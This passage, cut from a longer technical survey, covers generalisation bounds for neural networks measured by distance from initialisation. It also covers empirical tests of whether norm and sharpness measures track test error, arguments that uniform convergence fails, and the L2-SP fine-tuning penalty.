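Each input has n + 1 coordinates. Input xᵢ has the value 1/√2 in coordinate i, which identifies the example, and in the last coordinate, which is the same for every input. Its other coordinates are zero, so its length is 1.

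The reference matrix W⁰ has 2n rows. It multiplies the first n input coordinates by 2√2·ε to give the upper n outputs, and sets the lower n outputs to zero. W⁰xᵢ therefore has a single non-zero entry, 2ε in position i, which identifies the example. The spectral norm of W⁰ is 2√2·ε, or about 0.28, compared with 2 for the random 1024 by 1024 matrix.

Next come the labels. A ball of radius 1 in n dimensions has room for 2ⁿ points at least 1/2 apart, so every labelling y can have its own point z_y. Write z_y into the lower half of the last column of the matrix and change nothing else. This change has Frobenius norm ‖z_y‖, which is at most 1. Because all inputs share the last coordinate, the new matrix W satisfies

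Wxᵢ = (2ε·eᵢ, z_y/√2),

where eᵢ has 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The upper half identifies the example, and the lower half encodes the labels of all n examples at once.

Two output vectors for different examples differ by at least 2√2·ε in their upper halves, and two for different labellings differ by at least 0.35 in their lower halves. Any two of the n·2ⁿ vectors are therefore at least 2ε apart. To look up label i in the list, let f equal ε·yᵢ at the vector for example i and labelling y, where yᵢ = ±1. These values differ by at most 2ε, so f is 1-Lipschitz on these points, and any such function extends to the whole space with the same constant.

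The same f works for every labelling, and only W changes. For any random signs we draw, some W in the ball matches all of them, so the Rademacher complexity is at least 0.1 whether there are a hundred examples or a billion.

The singular values explain why this case differs from W⁰ = 0. When W⁰ = 0, the limit on the Frobenius norm ensures that only a few singular values exceed the target accuracy. Here W⁰ has n singular values, all equal to 2√2·ε, so its spectral norm is tiny but its Frobenius norm grows like √n, just as that of a random initial matrix grows with width. Linear predictors with a single output don't have this problem because ⟨w, x⟩ is one number and cannot hold both an index and a list of labels.

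The matrices in this construction are not extreme, but f is an extreme function, a lookup table with n·2ⁿ entries that resembles no activation in practical use. Magen and Shamir note that a variant with more rows works for functions that are Lipschitz with respect to the largest coordinate, which include activations based on a maximum. They leave open what happens when width and input dimension are also limited.

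### Learning without uniform convergence

The failure persists when f is convex, as are common losses for linear prediction with many classes. The convex version gives each labelling its own output coordinate instead of a point z_y, so there are 2ⁿ + n outputs, or more than a million for 20 inputs. For every pair of an example j and a labelling z with z_j = +1, f computes half the sum of their two outputs. It then takes the maximum of these values and the constant 0.35. With a slightly larger reference matrix, the maximum is 0.35 + 2ε when the current example has label +1, and 0.35 otherwise. Subtracting 0.35 + ε gives ε or −ε.

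Yet the convex problem is learnable from a number of examples that does not depend on the dimensions. The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which starts at W⁰, uses each example once, and moves W back to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. Let W* be the best matrix in the ball, V_t the gradient of the loss on example t, and ρ the Lipschitz constant of the loss. With step size η and inputs of norm at most 1,

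‖W_{t+1} − W*‖_F² ≤ ‖W_t − W*‖_F² − 2η⟨V_t, W_t − W*⟩ + η²ρ².

When we add up these inequalities over n steps, all the distances except the first and last cancel, so

Σ_t ⟨V_t, W_t − W*⟩ ≤ ‖W⁰ − W*‖_F²/(2η) + ηnρ²/2.

Setting η = B/(ρ√n) makes the right-hand side at most Bρ√n. By convexity, each term on the left is at least the loss of W_t on example t minus the loss of W* on it. Since W_t depends only on earlier examples, its loss on example t is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss. Dividing by n then shows that the average of the matrices W_t has an expected loss within Bρ/√n of the best in the ball, so B²ρ²/ε² examples are enough to get within ε of the best. The bound depends on W⁰ only through its distance from W*.

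Uniform convergence still fails. If a distribution picks each of 2n shattered inputs with equal probability, a sample of size n misses at least half of them. Some W in the ball has loss −ε on every input in the sample and ε on all the others (adding a constant would make the losses positive). Its average loss on the sample is −ε and its expected loss is at least 0, so the gap is at least ε at every sample size.

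A guarantee can thus hold for one algorithm whose output lies in a ball even when no guarantee holds for all the ball's members at once. Magen and Shamir note that earlier problems of this kind were synthetic and consider theirs arguably more natural, although its number of outputs is exponential in n. The guarantee does not transfer directly to neural networks. Their loss is not convex in the weights, and training usually reuses each example many times, so the loss on a reused example is no longer an unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

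### One hidden layer with ordinary activations

Ordinary activations rule out the lookup table above because they act on each hidden unit separately. The index of the example and the list of labels occupy different outputs, so these activations cannot combine them. For networks with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_k v_k σ(⟨w_k, x⟩), some bounds around non-zero initial weights depend only polynomially on the norms.

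Neyshabur, Li and colleagues proved one for ReLU networks in 2019. As Lei and Xie restate it for a single output, the gap is at most of order

(R/√n) · ( ‖W⁰‖₂‖v‖ + ‖W − W⁰‖_F‖v‖ + √H ),

up to logarithms. If the initial spectral norm, the distance and the top layer don't grow with width, neither do the first two terms. The √H is left over from the proof, which sets limits on the incoming and outgoing weights of every unit in advance and then has to allow for all possible choices of these limits. For inputs of norm 1 the leftover contributes √(H/n), so the bound is vacuous whenever there are more hidden units than examples.

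In 2022, Amit Daniely and Elad Granot proved a bound that avoids this term and holds for any Lipschitz activation, by counting the bits needed to describe a network approximately. According to Magen and Shamir, the bound still depends logarithmically on width and input dimension. Lei and Xie add that nobody can compute it on a trained network because its constants are too hard to track.

For smooth activations, Magen and Shamir removed even the logarithm. Smooth here means that the derivative of σ changes by at most μ times the change in its input. If σ is also ρ-Lipschitz with σ(0) = 0, the number of examples that brings the Rademacher complexity down to ε is of order

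(1/ε²) · ( 1 + R‖v‖ · [ ρ‖W⁰‖₂ + (μ + ρ) · B · (1 + R‖W⁰‖₂) ] )²,

up to factors logarithmic in n and the norms.

Their proof subtracts the output of the untrained hidden layer and studies what remains. Write the new weights of one unit as w⁰ + su, where u has length 1 and s is the distance the unit moved. The quotient

( σ(⟨w⁰, x⟩ + s⟨u, x⟩) − σ(⟨w⁰, x⟩) ) / s

is the change in the unit's output relative to that distance. For a smooth activation it is a Lipschitz function of three numbers, ⟨w⁰, x⟩, ⟨u, x⟩ and s. The proof can then let w⁰ range over all vectors of length up to ‖W⁰‖₂, instead of over the H rows of the initial matrix, and the width disappears.

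This step fails for the ReLU. If ⟨u, x⟩ = 1, the quotient is 1 when ⟨w⁰, x⟩ = 0 but 0 when ⟨w⁰, x⟩ = −s, so for small s a tiny change in the initial weights can change the quotient from 1 to 0. Magen and Shamir do not know whether the result requires smoothness, but the dependence on ‖W⁰‖₂ is necessary. If σ(z) = z and W⁰ is a multiple of the identity, the top layer alone produces every linear predictor of norm up to ‖W⁰‖₂‖v‖, even when B = 0.

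### Deep convolutional networks

For deeper networks, Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, accept a dependence on the number of weights and use the distance to control the effect of depth. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. With L layers, k by k kernels and c channels per layer, the network has P = Lk²c² weights. Each layer is equivalent to multiplication by a much larger matrix W_j. They measure distance by adding up spectral norms,

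β = Σ_j ‖W_j − W_j⁰‖₂,

and assume that each initial matrix has spectral norm 1 and that inputs have norm at most 1.

Write β_j for the distance of layer j, and use a ramp loss with margin γ ≤ 1. If one layer changes by some amount in spectral norm, the loss changes by at most that amount times (1/γ)·∏_j (1 + β_j). For a given total β, the product is largest when all layers have moved equally far, so it is at most (1 + β/L)^L, which is below e^β. It follows that (3βe^β/(γu))^P functions suffice to approximate every network in the ball to within u. The bound contains only the logarithm of this number, in which e^β becomes β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for β ≥ 5 is at most

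C · √( ( P(β + ln(1/γ)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ),

where C is a constant. For smaller β the main term is C(β/γ)√(P/n), so halving a short distance reduces the required sample by a factor of four. When the training loss is near zero, another version of the theorem shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Long and Sedghi's bound does not depend on the number of pixels, because one kernel serves every position. The 2017 covering bound does, if we treat the convolutions as ordinary matrices. Long and Sedghi compare the two in a case where every kernel starts as the identity and every entry then increases by 1/k². The covering bound grows in proportion to the number of pixels and like (c + 1)^L, while theirs grows like c^(3/2)·k·L.

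Their theorem also covers fully connected layers. Suppose L layers of width H start at the identity and each moves by 1 in spectral norm, equally far in every direction. For ten layers of width 1024 with γ = 1, the leading factor in the covering bound is 2^L·L^(3/2)·H, or about 33 million, while the new one is L·H, or about 10,000. Ignoring constants, the new bound requires about 10⁸ examples, ten for each of the 10 million weights. A bound based only on the number of weights requires the same. At distances of this size, the theorem therefore removes the exponential effect of depth but does not explain why a network can generalise with more weights than examples.

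In 2019 Long and Sedghi trained a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR10 with varying numbers of channels, learning rates and batch sizes. The generalisation gap rose with Pβ but stayed almost flat as P alone increased. They suggest that β falls as networks grow, and their measurements show a decline, though with large fluctuations. For the bound not to grow with P, β would have to shrink at least as fast as 1/√P.

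### The path norm of the change

Lei and Xie return to one hidden layer and replace the Frobenius distance by a norm that takes account of how much each unit contributes to the output:

κ = Σ_k |v_k| ‖w_k − w_k⁰‖.

The quantity κ is the path norm of the change in the hidden weights. If these weights go from W⁰ to W while the top layer stays fixed, the output at x changes by at most ρκ‖x‖, so a small κ means that the function has changed little.

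The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds κ by ‖W − W⁰‖_F‖v‖, but κ can be far smaller. Lei and Xie give the example of a network where every outgoing weight is 1/√H and only one unit moves. The table compares this case with movement spread over more units, at width 262,144 and a total Frobenius distance of 1.

| Units that move | Distance each moves | Frobenius distance | (2,1)-norm of the change | Path norm of the change |
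|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 4,096 | 1/64 | 1 | 64 | 0.125 |
| 262,144 | 1/512 | 1 | 512 | 1 |

Bounds that use the Frobenius distance do not distinguish between the three cases. κ has no advantage over the Frobenius distance when every unit moves equally far, which is close to what happens in very wide networks in the lazy regime. The gain therefore depends on training moving some units much more than others, or mostly moving units with small outgoing weights.

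For one output and any ρ-Lipschitz activation, the theorem implies that the Rademacher complexity is at most

(‖v‖/n) · √( Σᵢ Σ_k σ(⟨w_k⁰, xᵢ⟩)² ) + (2 + √5 + c_H) · ρκR/√n,

where κ and ‖v‖ stand for the largest values in the class and c_H grows like √(ln H). The first term is the complexity of a new top layer on the untrained hidden units. According to Lei and Xie, it does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, another standard scheme, and their measurements on MNIST agree. The second term comes from moving the hidden units.

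The proof uses the same quotient as the proof for smooth activations. Because that quotient behaves badly at small distances, the proof separates the units that moved by at most a threshold a from those that moved further. The units in the first group cannot have changed their outputs much, and together they contribute at most √(5H)·a·ρR‖v‖/√n, even if the group contains all H units.

For each unit that moved farther than a, the proof divides the change in the unit's output by the distance the unit moved. The total change in the network's output is then a linear combination of these quotients, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most κ. As in the standard path norm bound, the total change therefore matches random signs at most κ times as well as the best single quotient does.

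Lei and Xie bound the best quotient by sorting the distances into bands, from a to 2a, from 2a to 4a, and so on. Within a band the denominator varies by at most a factor of 2, so the complexity for one unit and one band is at most 2ρR/√n, twice that of a linear predictor of norm ρ. Taking the best over all units and bands adds a term that grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Setting a = κ/(√H‖v‖) reduces the contribution of the units that barely moved to √5·ρκR/√n, and the number of bands then grows only logarithmically with H. Dropping the smoothness assumption introduces c_H, which rises from about 8 at width 64 to about 12 at width 262,144.

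A lower bound for ReLU networks shows that most of this is unavoidable. Choose the unit whose initial weight vector is shortest, with length r₀, and set all other outgoing weights to zero. Within Frobenius distance B, this one unit can take any weight vector of length up to B − r₀. Because t = σ(t) − σ(−t), ReLU units of limited length have at least half the complexity of linear predictors. Hence the complexity of the ball is at least a constant times

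(B − r₀) · ‖v‖ · √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²)/n,

plus a constant fraction of the first term in the upper bound. The largest κ in this ball is B‖v‖, so the upper and lower bounds match up to constants and the logarithmic factor when B is well above r₀. The theorem does not apply to balls of radius below r₀.

### Values below 1

Lei and Xie scaled all inputs to norm 1 and computed their bound, with all its constants, for two sets of networks. The first set distinguishes two MNIST digits, with widths up to 2¹⁸ and 13,007 training images. The second set distinguishes aeroplanes from cars, with widths up to 2¹⁷ and 10,000 training images from CIFAR10. The widest MNIST network has about 268 million hidden weights, more than 20,000 per training image.

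The bound was the only one in the comparison to stay below 1 at every width on both datasets. The 2019 ReLU bound exceeds 1 at width 2¹⁸, where its leftover √(H/n) term alone is 4.5. The comparison omits the smoothness parameter from the bound that requires smooth activations, which makes that bound look better than it should for a ReLU network.

With the paper's constants, the part of the bound that contains κ is at most about 0.28·(κ + 1) at the largest MNIST width, or about 0.56 when κ = 1. The low values therefore depend on κ staying small. Lei and Xie found that κ hardly changed with width on MNIST.

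A value below 1 is still weak evidence in a problem with two classes. The bound limits the gap between training and test ramp loss with margin 1, so a guarantee on the error rate must also include the training loss. Random guessing between two equally common classes is wrong half the time, so a guarantee between 0.5 and 1 does not show that the network has learned anything. The 2017 PAC-Bayes bounds of 0.16 to 0.22 for MNIST networks with added noise were much stronger.

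Training was also short, stopping when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR10. Training until the network fits every example with a large margin would probably move the weights farther and raise κ. More classes would also tend to raise κ, because it includes the outgoing weights to every class. Lei and Xie leave deeper and convolutional networks to future work, and Magen and Shamir had already listed deeper networks with non-zero initial weights as an open problem in 2023.

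## Do these quantities track test error?

Whether a norm explains generalisation depends on whether the resulting bound on the error rate is below 1, whether networks with a smaller norm have a smaller generalisation gap, and whether changing the norm changes the test error. A bound of 50 could still rank networks correctly by generalisation gap, and a norm could rank them correctly without affecting test error.

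Most norm bounds are far above 1. Exceptions include Dziugaite and Roy's optimised PAC-Bayes bounds and Lei and Xie's values for shallow networks with two classes. Even a low bound may explain little. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined very tight bounds from Lotfi and colleagues (2022) for a compressed network with rounded weights. As n grew, the compressed network's large training error rose towards its test error, while the divergence term hardly changed. The bound was tight mainly because it included a training error close to the test error, whereas ordinary networks often have a training error near zero.

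### Ranking 2,187 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large test of whether such quantities correctly rank networks by test error. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). All combinations give 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss would have predicted which networks generalise.

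The score is Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of network pairs that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A measure orders a pair correctly if the network with the larger value also has the larger generalisation gap. A τ of 0.37 therefore means the measure orders about 69% of pairs correctly.

A measure can get a good τ just by detecting a network's depth. In this experiment, one that did so and otherwise guessed would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all groups and then over the seven settings. A measure that detects only depth gets just 0.11 on this second score, Ψ.

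| Measure | Learning rate | Dropout | Depth | Width | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.67 | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.72 | −0.83 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.17 | −0.52 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
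| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Sharpness here is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, in the worst direction, that keeps the training error at or below 10%. Measuring the change relative to the size of each weight gave the best Ψ in the table, slightly above the Ψ for the true gap with a little noise added.

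Networks whose weights moved farther from initialisation tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, the reverse of the expected ordering. Higher learning rates and more dropout usually reduce the gap, and the negative correlations mean that they also tended to move the weights farther. The correlation stayed negative among networks trained without weight decay. When width varied, where distance was expected to have an advantage, it predicted the gap no better than the number of weights did. Nagarajan and Kolter had found that distance rises with the share of random labels, but Jiang and colleagues deliberately avoided random labels because they considered them an artificial way to vary the gap. Distance can therefore distinguish memorising from learning and still fail to rank well-trained networks by their gaps.

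The spectral bound did even worse. Measuring its weights from zero instead of from initialisation improved the score, but it remained negative. Jiang and colleagues also computed a conditional mutual information, which ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative. By this measure, the spectral bound was the most informative of the norm measures. Most of its information was about depth, as deeper networks had larger spectral bounds and smaller generalisation gaps.

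These reversed rankings contradict no theorem, and they come from small networks that used no data augmentation and only classified images.

### Worst case instead of average

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) challenges the averaging, arguing that a theory is only as strong as its weakest prediction and that a good average can hide complete failures. It compares pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as depth 2 and depth 3, with ten training runs of each. A measure's sign-error is the share of the resulting 100 pairs of networks for which it predicts the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. Its robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over all pairs of settings.

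Across 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR10 and SVHN, every measure had a robust sign-error of 100%, meaning that for at least one change of setting, it got the direction of the effect on generalisation wrong every time.

That standard is severe, because a measure fails it by getting one pair of settings wrong, so the breakdown by setting is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although the product of Frobenius norms sometimes rose with n in shallow, narrow networks. Many measures failed to predict the effect of depth in most comparisons. Width hardly changed the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings showed a difference larger than the noise. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such noise, so their scores for width deserve little weight.

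The two studies disagree about how well these measures predict the effects of depth and learning rate. On CIFAR10, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip on average, whereas the path norm had scored 0.93 in the earlier study. For learning rate, they found that norm measures did better than the others, although distance had scored −0.72 in the earlier study. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and none of the later ones did, so these correlations may depend heavily on which networks are trained. But both studies found that the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well on average, and that spectral measures did badly.

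### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis tested whether a measure stays stable when a small change in training barely affects test error. They trained ResNet-50 on increasingly large samples of FashionMNIST and measured the path norm, which had done best among the norm measures in the 2019 study. With stochastic gradient descent, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude.

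Distance from initialisation was also unstable. Zhang and Louis divide it by √n, where n is the number of training examples, as in a generalisation bound. For DenseNet-121, another image network, the result fell steadily with n under gradient descent with momentum. Under Adam it fell and then rose, because the distance began to grow faster than √n. In ResNet-50, the distance also kept increasing under Adam after the network had fitted every training example, but levelled off under momentum.

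They also propose a score for instability, and by this score the number of weights is almost perfectly stable. But stability is not enough, because the number of weights ranked the networks of Jiang and colleagues in the wrong direction.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It considers a norm and sharpness together without combining them into one number. It compares only pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and a lower norm, and counts how often that network still has the larger gap. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows this contradiction rate with sharpness averaged over fairly large random changes to the weights.

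| Norm paired with sharpness | ResNet18 | Four architectures pooled | WideResNet without normalisation layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 1.5% | 2.1% | 31.3% |
| Euclidean norm of all weights | 3.0% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| Path norm | 8.6% | 36.8% | 41.9% |
| Product of spectral norms | 14.0% | 28.2% | 38.5% |

The function norm is the size of the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average score. It depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the layers without changing that function leaves the norm unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found that the weight norm tracked test error almost as well as the function norm within one architecture, but it ranked about three in ten pairs of networks wrongly when they pooled architectures. They did not test distance from initialisation.

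The gap in this comparison is a difference in loss, not in error rate. Assuming this is the usual cross-entropy loss, larger scores increase the loss on each confident mistake, so part of the function norm's success may come from the scale of the scores. The same comparison with error rates would be useful.

Other recent work favours sharpness. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that norms alone have not explained generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its measure has a stronger rank correlation with the generalisation gap than other sharpness measures do, but its plots use the free-parameter value that gave the highest correlation, which biases the comparison towards the new measure. The 2019 conclusion about norms alone therefore still holds, but a norm combined with sharpness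 can be informative among similar networks.

### Changing the norm

Even a strong correlation does not show that the norm affects test error. Dziugaite and colleagues explain this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the smallest weight vector giving every training example a margin of at least 1. The norm of the learned weights gives a bound on the classifier's error, and the bound may even match the true error. But multiplying those weights by 100 increases the norm without changing any prediction. Data that are easy to separate make both the learned norm and the error small.

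Deep networks with normalisation layers allow a similar intervention during training, because multiplying all their weights by a positive constant leaves their function unchanged, at least in the idealised case. Zhang and Louis prove that training such a network with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives the same function at every step as training it with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted decay. After t steps, the weights in the second run are α⁻ᵗ times those in the first, for some α just below 1. With α = 0.9995, the weights and any norm proportional to them are about 22,000 times larger after 20,000 steps, but the test error is identical.

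Adding a norm to the training loss as a penalty is a less decisive test. Jiang and colleagues note that the penalty may fail to help because it makes optimisation harder, or because ordinary training already keeps the norm small. Even if the penalty helps, the norm may still be a poor guide to which networks generalise. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which often improves test performance even though rescaling the weights can change their squared norm without changing the function.

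In the lazy-training experiments of Chizat and colleagues, networks that moved less from initialisation were less accurate, so a small distance is not a reliable sign of good generalisation. Limiting the distance directly has worked better in fine-tuning, where the starting weights already contain useful features.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

A bound should at least shrink as the training set grows. Suppose the distance r from initialisation grows like n^0.3, within the range that Nagarajan and Kolter measured in 2017. A bound proportional to r^L/√n then behaves like

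n^(0.3L) / n^0.5 = n^(0.3L − 0.5).

For one layer the exponent is −0.2 and the bound shrinks. For two layers it is 0.1, for five layers 1, and for every depth of two or more the bound grows. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 examples multiplies it by 0.46 with one layer, 1.5 with two and 50 with five. If the distance grows like n^a instead, the bound grows whenever a exceeds 1/(2L), which for ten layers is only 0.05. (Real bounds contain the norm of the whole matrix, including its initial value, so they grow more slowly while r is still small beside that value.)

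Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of width 1024 on MNIST, using a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples n increased, test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n.

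The two spectral bounds from 2017 grew at least like n^0.68. A rough calculation gives nearly the same rate. If the product of five spectral norms is proportional to n, each norm grows like n^0.2, and the ratio of distance to spectral norm then also grows like n^0.2. Multiplying the product by this ratio and dividing by √n gives n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = n^0.7. At the measured rates, fifty times as much data makes the bounds 14 times larger and the test error more than five times smaller. A bound based on counting weights is also far too large, but it falls like 1/√n.

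Nagarajan and Kolter also trained from the same initial weights on two independent samples, and the distance between the two sets of trained weights grew with the sample size n. A ball that contains the trained weights for most samples therefore cannot have a fixed radius, whichever reference point it is centred on. Distance also grew with n when they trained with squared-error loss, and the choice of margin made little difference. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal.

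### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better description of the trained weights could fix such bounds. They argue that in some settings no description can, because the problem is uniform convergence itself.

1. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a set of unusual samples with total probability δ. On every remaining sample, it must cover the gap of every predictor in its class. The smallest class that is any use contains only the predictors that training produces from those remaining samples.
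2. For nearly every sample S, the trained predictor has an expected error of at most a small ε.
3. For nearly every S, there is a "bad" sample S′ of the same size on which the predictor trained on S gets every example wrong.
4. If S is drawn at random, S′ has the same distribution as S.

Because S′ has the same distribution as S, it also falls in the ignored set with probability at most δ. When δ is at most 1/4, the probability that any of the required conditions fails is below 1, so there is some S for which neither S nor S′ is ignored and the other premises hold. The class then contains the predictor trained on S, which has error 1 on S′ but expected error at most ε. Since the bound must hold on S′, it must be at least 1 − ε, even though the true generalisation gap is tiny.

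In their linear example, each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with variance 32/D in each, so its squared length is about 32. One pass of gradient descent from zero over the n training inputs sets the weights to the sum of those inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the score, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). For D = 1,000n this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier mislabels about four in 100,000 new inputs.

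The weights contain each training example's noise, which adds about 32y to that example's score. If we keep the first part of every training input and reverse the sign of its noise, the new sample is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Its scores are about 4y − 32y = −28y, so every prediction is wrong.

The norm bound for linear predictors fails here in the way the experiments suggest, because the term 2BR/(γ√n) does not shrink as n grows. The weights have length B = 6√n, which is also their distance from initialisation. The inputs have length R of about 5.7 and the training margin γ is about 36, so the term is about 1.9 for every n.

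Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to separate two classes, which lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.1. They used n training points, with n between 4,096 and 65,536, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. To build the bad sample, they moved each training point straight to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. Points are uniform on both spheres, so the new sample has the same distribution as the old one. The network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. Random test points are almost never that close to a training point, so the bulges add little to the test error. The bad sample was found by experiment here, while in the linear example its existence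 is proved.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many microscopic irregularities. The experiment with spheres does not establish this for photographs or text. Their argument concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and would not apply to a truly one-sided bound. PAC-Bayes bounds usually look one-sided, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that the argument still applies to them in their settings. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* acknowledges that uniform convergence might still work when training includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

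Uniform convergence can fail here without contradicting the classical theorems that make it necessary for learning in classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that those theorems concern whether a whole hypothesis class is learnable, and do not imply that uniform convergence explains how one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

### Uniform convergence for a surrogate

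Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned predictor may belong to no suitable class, and apply uniform convergence to a different one. Let f be the learned predictor and g a surrogate for it, which may depend on the data and need not be computable in practice. On average over samples,

L(f) − L̂(f) = [L(f) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L̂(f)].

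The identity holds for any g. A good surrogate g behaves like f but lacks its irregularities, so uniform convergence can bound the middle bracket. The other two brackets need separate arguments.

Negrea and colleagues' main example is linear regression with more dimensions than data points, where f is the smallest weight vector that fits the noisy labels exactly. They prove that no class that contains f with probability above 2/3 has a uniform bound that shrinks to zero. They take g to be the smallest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. These surrogates have a uniform bound that shrinks to zero under conditions that Peter Bartlett and others introduced for "benign" overfitting. (The paper's first version claimed slightly weaker conditions, but its proof contained an error that was later corrected.) A second example simplifies Nagarajan and Kolter's construction,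 and shows that discarding a few bits of information about the sample is enough to restore uniform convergence there.

How much this helps depends on the size of the other brackets. In the linear example with Gaussian noise, an obvious surrogate is the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This surrogate is the same for every sample and makes no errors, so the middle bracket is zero. The first bracket then contains the whole expected error of f, and bounding it requires showing directly that the noise weights do little harm on new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter had similarly objected that a bound for the modified classifier does not fully explain why the original one generalises.

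### Limits on any bound

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove limits on generalisation bounds that do not depend on uniform convergence. They ask whether any bound computed from the training sample and the learned predictor can be close to the true error for all algorithms and distributions.

A bound C(h) that depends only on the predictor h cannot always be tight when the class of predictors is very rich. Suppose some h in the class labels the data without error, and an algorithm returns the predictor with the smallest C among those with zero training error. Since h also fits the sample, the output's C is at most C(h), and so is its expected error. But no algorithm can learn every h in a very rich class from too few examples. For some h the output's expected error is therefore large, so C(h) must be large too, even though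 h itself makes no errors. The bound is then loose for any algorithm that finds h.

The quantitative theorem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. If the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, every estimate of the error is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem applies there to any class that can fit every labelling of some set of 100,000 inputs. A ReLU network with about 203,000 weights can do that, by the construction of Zhang and colleagues.

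Bounds that also use knowledge of the algorithm face a trade-off between what the algorithm can learn and how accurately its error can be estimated. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of the input are 1. If an algorithm learns a suitable collection of parity functions, no estimate of its error can be accurate to within 1/4 on every distribution. With 11 labels and a generalisation of parities, the figure rises to 0.45.

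Gastpar and colleagues believe that the first theorem covers bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, but acknowledge that others disagree. The theorem's "49%" includes labellings that no real task would produce, so a norm bound could still be tight for natural images and gradient descent. Proving that would require assumptions about the data or the training algorithm that most published norm bounds lack.

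## Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights

Random initial weights contain no information about any task, so there is little reason to keep a network close to them except to get a tighter generalisation bound. A network pretrained on ImageNet, however, already computes features that suit many other image tasks, and fine-tuning on a few thousand new images can destroy them. As long as the new images played no part in pretraining, the pretrained weights are also independent of the new sample, as the bounds for balls around them require. The radius of the ball can then be a hyperparameter of the training algorithm.

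### The L2-SP penalty

Before 2018, fine-tuning usually combined pretrained starting weights with ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights away from their starting values. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, replaced weight decay with the penalty

(α/2) ‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2) ‖u‖².

Here w contains the weights inherited from the pretrained network, w⁰ their pretrained values, and u the weights of the new final layer, which has no pretrained counterpart because the classes have changed. The penalty is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", and is a form of biased regularisation centred on the pretrained weights.

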